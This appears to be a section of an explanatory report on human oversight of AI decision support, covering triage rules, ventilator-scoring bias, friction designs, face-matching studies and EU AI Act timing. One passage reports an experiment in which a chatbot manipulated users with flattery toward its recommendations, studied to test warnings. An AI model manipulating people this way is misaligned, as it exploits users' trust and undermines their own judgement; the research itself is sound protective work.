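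It is also possible that nobody with authority chose the rule. The developers may have ranked patients by survival because hospitals record deaths but not fairness, and the service may have bought the software without noticing that this was a moral choice. The dispatcher could still be blameless for accepting the recommendation, since she had no safe alternative and no time to question the ranking. But the service would have to tell the man's family that it had never considered whether his remaining years should count.

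## Deciding in advance and slowing the decision down

The ambulance service has months to decide whether the patient more likely to survive should come first, while the dispatcher has 20 seconds. If the service settles the question before anyone calls, she has less to think about in those 20 seconds. Organisations can also use friction, a design feature that makes people stop and think before accepting a recommendation, but this takes up some of the dispatcher's time.

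### From full negotiation to a stored rule

Contractualism is the view that the right decision is the one everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Finding out what they would agree to can take more time than is available. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore describe a scale of quicker substitutes. They propose these for AI systems but take them from research on how people make moral decisions.

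Moral judgement takes the most time and effort when the people affected meet and negotiate about the case in front of them. It takes less for one person to imagine the negotiation and work out what each side would say, and less still to ask what would happen if everybody followed a certain rule. It takes the least when someone applies a stored ("cached") rule without going back to the reasons for it.

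People can also negotiate about a whole class of cases instead of a single one, as a parliament or a citizens' assembly does. A triage protocol combines this negotiation with quick rule-following, because a committee argues about the rule once and staff then apply it many times. If 12 people each spend 100 hours on a rule that dispatchers use in 1,000 calls, that amounts to 72 minutes of thought per call. The committee can consider many people and look far ahead, which the dispatcher has no time to do.

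Levine and colleagues also give a formula for choosing a method. It multiplies together the gains each affected person can expect from the resulting decision, then subtracts a term for the resources the method uses. Multiplying favours decisions that benefit everyone, since one tiny gain makes the product small.

For example, a stored rule might give two neighbours gains of 3 and 2 units and take 1 unit of effort, while negotiating would give them 4 and 3 but take 8 units of effort. If the score is the product of the gains minus the effort, the rule is better, by 5 to 4. If every gain were twice as large and the effort stayed the same, negotiating would be better, by 40 to 23. More thought is worth the effort when more is at stake, provided there is time for it.

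To illustrate the trade-off, Levine and colleagues gave language models 240 invented dilemmas, such as whether to open an absent colleague's protected file without permission. The usual rule gave the right answer in half of them, while breaking it would benefit everyone in the other half. Models told to apply rules wrote short answers and did well on the first kind of dilemma but badly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a suitable method before answering came in between.

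The researchers defined the right answer to the hard cases as the one a negotiation would produce, which favoured simulated negotiation. The experiment shows that a model can save effort by using rules where they fit, but it can't show that negotiation leads to morally better answers.

### What people would accept before the emergency

Once the two patients are waiting, the formula doesn't help the dispatcher choose between them. Whoever doesn't get the ambulance gains nothing, so the product is zero either way. The two people would have to agree on a rule earlier, when both can still expect to gain from having one.

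Two hypothetical residents, A and B, will one day need the same ambulance. As in the dispatcher's case, the stronger patient has a 60% chance of survival with the ambulance, the weaker has a 40% chance, and whoever waits will die. The table compares tossing a coin with sending the ambulance to the patient more likely to survive.

| How often A is the stronger patient | Rule | A's chance of survival | B's chance of survival | Product |
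|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Likelier survivor | 30% | 30% | 0.090 |
| Half the time | Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 0.063 |
| One time in ten | Likelier survivor | 6% | 54% | 0.032 |
| One time in ten | Coin toss | 21% | 29% | 0.061 |

If neither resident knows who will be weaker, both do better with the survival rule. If A has a chronic illness, the formula selects the coin toss, even though the survival rule still saves 60 lives in every 100 such emergencies and the coin toss saves only 50. People who want to save as many lives as possible will reject the formula, while those who think a rule must be acceptable to the people it treats worst will reject the survival rule. Deciding in advance gives people time to discuss this disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

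### Rationing ventilators

Hospitals faced this problem in 2020, when they feared that Covid-19 would leave them with too few ventilators. New York State's 2015 guidelines for such a shortage gave the decision to a triage officer or committee, so that the doctor at the bedside would not have to choose between patients. The officer was to rank patients by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives up to four points for problems in each of six organ systems. A patient with 6 points belonged to the highest-priority group, one with 8 to the middle group and one with 12 to the lowest. A lottery decided between patients in the same group.

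A score like this spares staff a lot of moral reasoning, but it can be wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others. Ashana and colleagues tested SOFA on the records of more than 100,000 US hospital patients in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021). It overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. In a simulated shortage, it wrongly kept 9.4% of Black patients out of the highest-priority group.

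Part of the problem was creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure how well the kidneys work. Someone with long-standing kidney disease can get two points for creatinine even when their kidneys are no worse than they were a year ago. Those two points can raise a score from 6 to 8 and move the patient out of the top group. Kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so this affects them more. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

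That correction makes the estimates more accurate, but it doesn't show that priority should depend on survival. Even with perfect estimates, many chronically ill people would come last, and some of them are ill because they were poor or had bad medical care. Whether a fair protocol should make up for this is a moral question.

The ventilator example shows the main strength and the main danger of stored rules. Because the rule was written down, researchers could test it on old records and find the fault, which they couldn't have done with a tired doctor's intuitions. But a fault in a shared protocol affects every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors using their own judgement make different mistakes.

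### Cases the rule does not fit

Rules also fail when circumstances change. Levine and colleagues give the example of a road sign marked "emergency vehicles only". A doctor hurrying to a patient in an ordinary car should probably ignore it, and an ambulance driver on a social visit shouldn't rely on it. People can make such exceptions because they know what the sign is for.

The dispatcher likewise needs to know the reason for her ranking. If an off-duty doctor with a defibrillator has stopped to help the woman, that reason may no longer apply. The service could show it in one line on the screen, such as "Ranked by chance of survival only", which takes a second or two to read.

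Rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, leave room for exceptions in a different way, because they often permit force without requiring it. A rule that let soldiers fire at anyone shooting a machine gun would have allowed Ellison's squad to fire at the two wedding guests in Kirkuk, but he could still have ordered the squad to hold their fire.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe proposals for military teams to assign moral decisions to particular phases of an operation, including before it starts, so that the person who decides has the authority, knowledge and time to do so. Commanders can decide beforehand how much risk to civilians they will accept for a given kind of target, but they can't decide in advance how to interpret what someone sees during the operation, such as a frightened face in a car window.

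### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

The use of friction to slow decisions predates AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves consider other explanations. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is an influential early test of adding friction to decisions made with AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited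 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with friction followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice at once. But the people with friction still did much worse than people who had no AI. Friction made no significant difference to overreliance in the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement (26% with friction, 30% without).

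Friction raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the questions the AI got wrong but by only one point overall, so it must have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right. A rough calculation gives a drop of about 5 points, from 72% to 67%. With those figures, friction increases accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, the same friction would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

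Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forms of friction, so we can't tell from the experiment which one is best. People also tended to trust and like a design more if they made worse decisions with it when the AI was wrong. An employer who lets staff pick the system they prefer may therefore get one that encourages overreliance. Friction also gave more benefit to people who enjoy thinking hard, who presumably needed it less.

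### The face-matching experiments of 2026

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested similar ideas with a much more accurate AI. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the AI was right 92.5% of the time. In three experiments, delaying the AI's advice or making it optional never significantly improved overall performance. Kokje and colleagues conclude that separating judgement from advice can reduce overreliance but increases under-reliance.

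Their first experiment, with 80 people, fits this conclusion fairly well. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's verdict, they asked for it on only 27% of the pairs. Compared with automatic advice, they were slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the latter difference was not significant. Those who asked for the verdict usually followed it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

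In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but could ask for a score showing how similar the AI rated the faces. They agreed with the AI less often when they asked for the score. They may have asked for it on pairs where they already doubted the verdict, so this doesn't show that the score made them sceptical.

The last experiment is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Its 86 participants judged some pairs with the AI's verdict on the screen. For other pairs, they answered first, and if the AI's verdict was different, they saw it and answered again. The figures are shares of all decisions in each version.

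| Final decision | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistake as the AI | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Mistake although the AI was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Correct | 92.30% | 93.17% |

In the answer-first version, people switched to a wrong AI verdict in only 0.90% of decisions. Counting only those switches, overreliance fell by more than half. But in another 1.92% of decisions, people made the AI's mistake on their own, and because its verdict matched theirs, they had no prompt to reconsider. Counting both groups, they shared the AI's mistakes slightly more often than people who saw its verdict at once.

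Under-reliance also fell in this experiment, even though people who had answered wrongly kept their answer 41% of the time after the AI correctly contradicted them. Such contradictions occurred on only about 11% of the pairs the AI got right, so they added little to under-reliance overall. Kokje and colleagues' figures therefore don't show the trade-off they describe when people answer first, though it is plausible for advice on demand.

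Answering first also takes time, as the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues showed, and the dispatcher has none to spare. A compulsory 30-second wait would end ten seconds after the ambulance passed the junction.

### Questions that challenge the user

Making people wait gives them time to think but doesn't guide their thinking. Reflection machines, as Jovchevski and colleagues describe them, present questions about the system's recommendation, such as why the system made it, whether there is another explanation, or what the system may have overlooked. They give no recommendation of their own. For example, a reflection machine might show that a patient is unlike most of those in the system's records and prompt the user to consider whether that matters.

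One objection is that people could defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions instead of stating facts, so there is less to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because questions can also steer people. Asking "Have you considered that he is only 30?" favours the man, and never asking about the woman's sick husband would favour him too.

Staff may also start to answer automatically, a risk that Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest follow-up questions that vary with the user's answer. They propose reflection machines but don't measure the effects, and they recommend this kind of friction only for tasks without severe time pressure.

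Other experiments provide some support for asking people questions. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made predictions about diabetes more accurate. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason help them recognise flawed claims.

However, more effort isn't always better. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery. Without protection, they followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A well-timed warning reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, it had no detectable benefit. The researchers suggest that writing distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. With only 30 people in each group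 and no real consequences, the experiment can't rule out that a written reply helps a little.

Results from decisions closer to the dispatcher's are also discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which friction did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* mentions findings that friction can worsen automation bias, and that doctors stop paying attention to warnings because they get so many, a problem called "alert fatigue".

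Changing the advice may work better than making people wait for it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion. Recommendations from a biased system swayed people's decisions, but descriptive flags from it did not. The dispatcher's screen could likewise show the 60% and the 40% without highlighting either patient. This takes no extra time to read, but she must then make the moral choice herself, so it works best if the service has already given her a rule.

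### Showing what would defeat the recommendation

A defeater is information that gives someone a reason not to follow a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a proposal by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) to build defeaters into decision support systems. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis for the recommendation, for example "This estimate doesn't use the call notes." A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as "According to the notes, she stopped breathing several minutes ago." Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, because they show contrary evidence to people who might not have looked for it.

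Defeaters suit hurried decisions better than reflection machines because they can make checking faster. In the checking model, a reviewer with 20 seconds finds 8% of errors if τ, the measure of how hard errors are to find, is 240 seconds, and 86% if a good defeater cuts τ to 10 seconds. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such gains are possible, at least when the error is as obvious as a route through a wall.

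Jovchevski and colleagues warn that users may feel overloaded by too many defeaters or learn to ignore them. A system can also display only evidence that it has and that its developers thought relevant. Nobody at Minab would have seen a warning about the playground if the software had checked the database only against itself.

A defeater can concern values as well as facts. A dispatcher who reads "This ranking ignores remaining years of life" learns that a moral choice has been made for her, though she learns nothing new about either patient.

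### Putting competing values side by side

A system could go further and show what each of several values recommends. With the figures from the previous section, the dispatcher's screen might look like this:

| What matters | Ambulance to the woman | Ambulance to the man | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of saving a life | 60% | 40% | The woman |
| Expected years of life saved | 9 | 20 | The man |
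| Equal claims | – | – | A coin toss |

This display makes it much harder to mistake a moral choice for a medical estimate. It may also keep people from adopting whichever argument they heard last, as many cadets seemed to do in Tossell and colleagues' experiment. But the cadets heard the arguments one after the other, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they see both together.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a related approach to face recognition for public safety, in which a conversational agent presents people with opposing views and asks them to explain the trade-offs they would accept. This could take an hour, which is fine for officials deciding whether to use face recognition at all. The dispatcher would have only 20 seconds to weigh the table's three rows, and she would be reconsidering a question that a stored rule is supposed to settle. The table therefore belongs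 in the meeting where the service chooses its rule.

Even at that meeting, people can get the table wrong, because someone has to decide which values get a row, and a value left out is as easy to miss as before. The table above, for example, leaves out the man's young child and the woman's sick husband.

### When a pause helps and when it kills

The checking model shows why the source of the time shortage matters for friction. In this example, a reviewer who would otherwise accept every recommendation at once has to check each one for 60 seconds. As before, one recommendation in ten is wrong, and a wrong one does 100 units of harm. The table leaves out the reviewer's own effort.

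| Type of error | Harm the check prevents | Net benefit if delay harms nobody | Net benefit if each second does 0.05 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find (τ = 60 seconds) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Hard to find (τ = 240 seconds) | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

When an organisation creates the shortage of time, as with a quota for reviewing benefits, a pause mostly gives back time the organisation took away. When the shortage is inherent, every second of the pause harms the patient. The pause can still be worthwhile if errors are easy to find, but otherwise it does more harm than good. If the reviewer only waits for the button to unlock, the pause prevents no errors and adds 3 units of harm in the urgent case.

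Organisations should therefore slow down decisions that can wait. A benefits office could require officials to write down a reason before stopping a payment, but let them continue one with a single click. An army could require a recent image and a second opinion before striking a building, but not before shooting down an incoming missile. Emergency control room staff can work through hard questions better in drills and reviews of past calls than during a call.

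Jovchevski and colleagues point out that some organisations do the reverse, requiring extensive justification from staff who depart from a system's recommendation. This makes rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it, which encourages the deference that friction should prevent. An organisation that requires staff to give reasons for every override should at least also require reasons when they accept a harmful recommendation.

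### Fewer cases and more people

Slowing each decision without adding staff creates a queue. An official who spends 20 seconds on each file gets through 180 an hour. If the software adds a 40-second pause, the official gets through 60, leaving 120 files waiting after an hour and 960 after an eight-hour day. The manager then has to hire two more officials, send fewer files for review or remove the pause.

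Spending five minutes on each file would take 15 officials, which may be more than the office can afford. It could instead review some recommendations more closely than others. If only one in ten would stop or reduce a payment, that is 18 an hour, and one full-time and one half-time official could spend five minutes on each. The office would then have to accept more mistakes in the other nine-tenths, such as continued payments to people who no longer qualify.

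A limit on the number of cases per person protects the time reviewers have for each decision better than an instruction to be careful. In air traffic control, each sector of airspace has a maximum number of aircraft that its controllers can handle, and planners hold flights on the ground if too many would arrive at once. An office could likewise stop its software from issuing recommendations when the reviewers' queue is full.

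Officials given more time won't necessarily use it for checking, especially if they bear none of the harm from a mistake. What their employer holds them accountable for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Skitka and others in which people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Being accountable for tracking, a different part of the task, didn't help. An employer who limits the number of files but still rewards speed may therefore gain little.

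Extra staff can help with an inherent shortage of time if they can divide the work. One dispatcher could read the notes while another listens to the recording of the call. But two people can't make a moral judgement in half the time, and they may need longer if they disagree. A second ambulance would help more than a second dispatcher, because nobody would have to choose between the patients.

### What EU law requires, and from when

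Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

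The high-risk category includes systems that set priorities for emergency services, triage patients in emergencies or help authorities decide who is entitled to essential benefits. The rule would therefore apply to the dispatcher's software if she worked in the EU. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the target reviews discussed earlier.

Article 14 does not yet apply to the dispatcher's software. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before that date, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products. As of early December 2026, the ambulance service therefore has almost a year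 to comply.

The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and users of AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Even when Article 14 applies, knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. In *AI Watchdog*, briefing people beforehand about manipulation didn't significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Another warning did reduce this, but it didn't make people more likely to say they had noticed manipulation.

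Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of reviews per person. An employer could train officials to recognise automation bias, give them a button for rejecting recommendations and still expect 180 decisions an hour, although a regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed.
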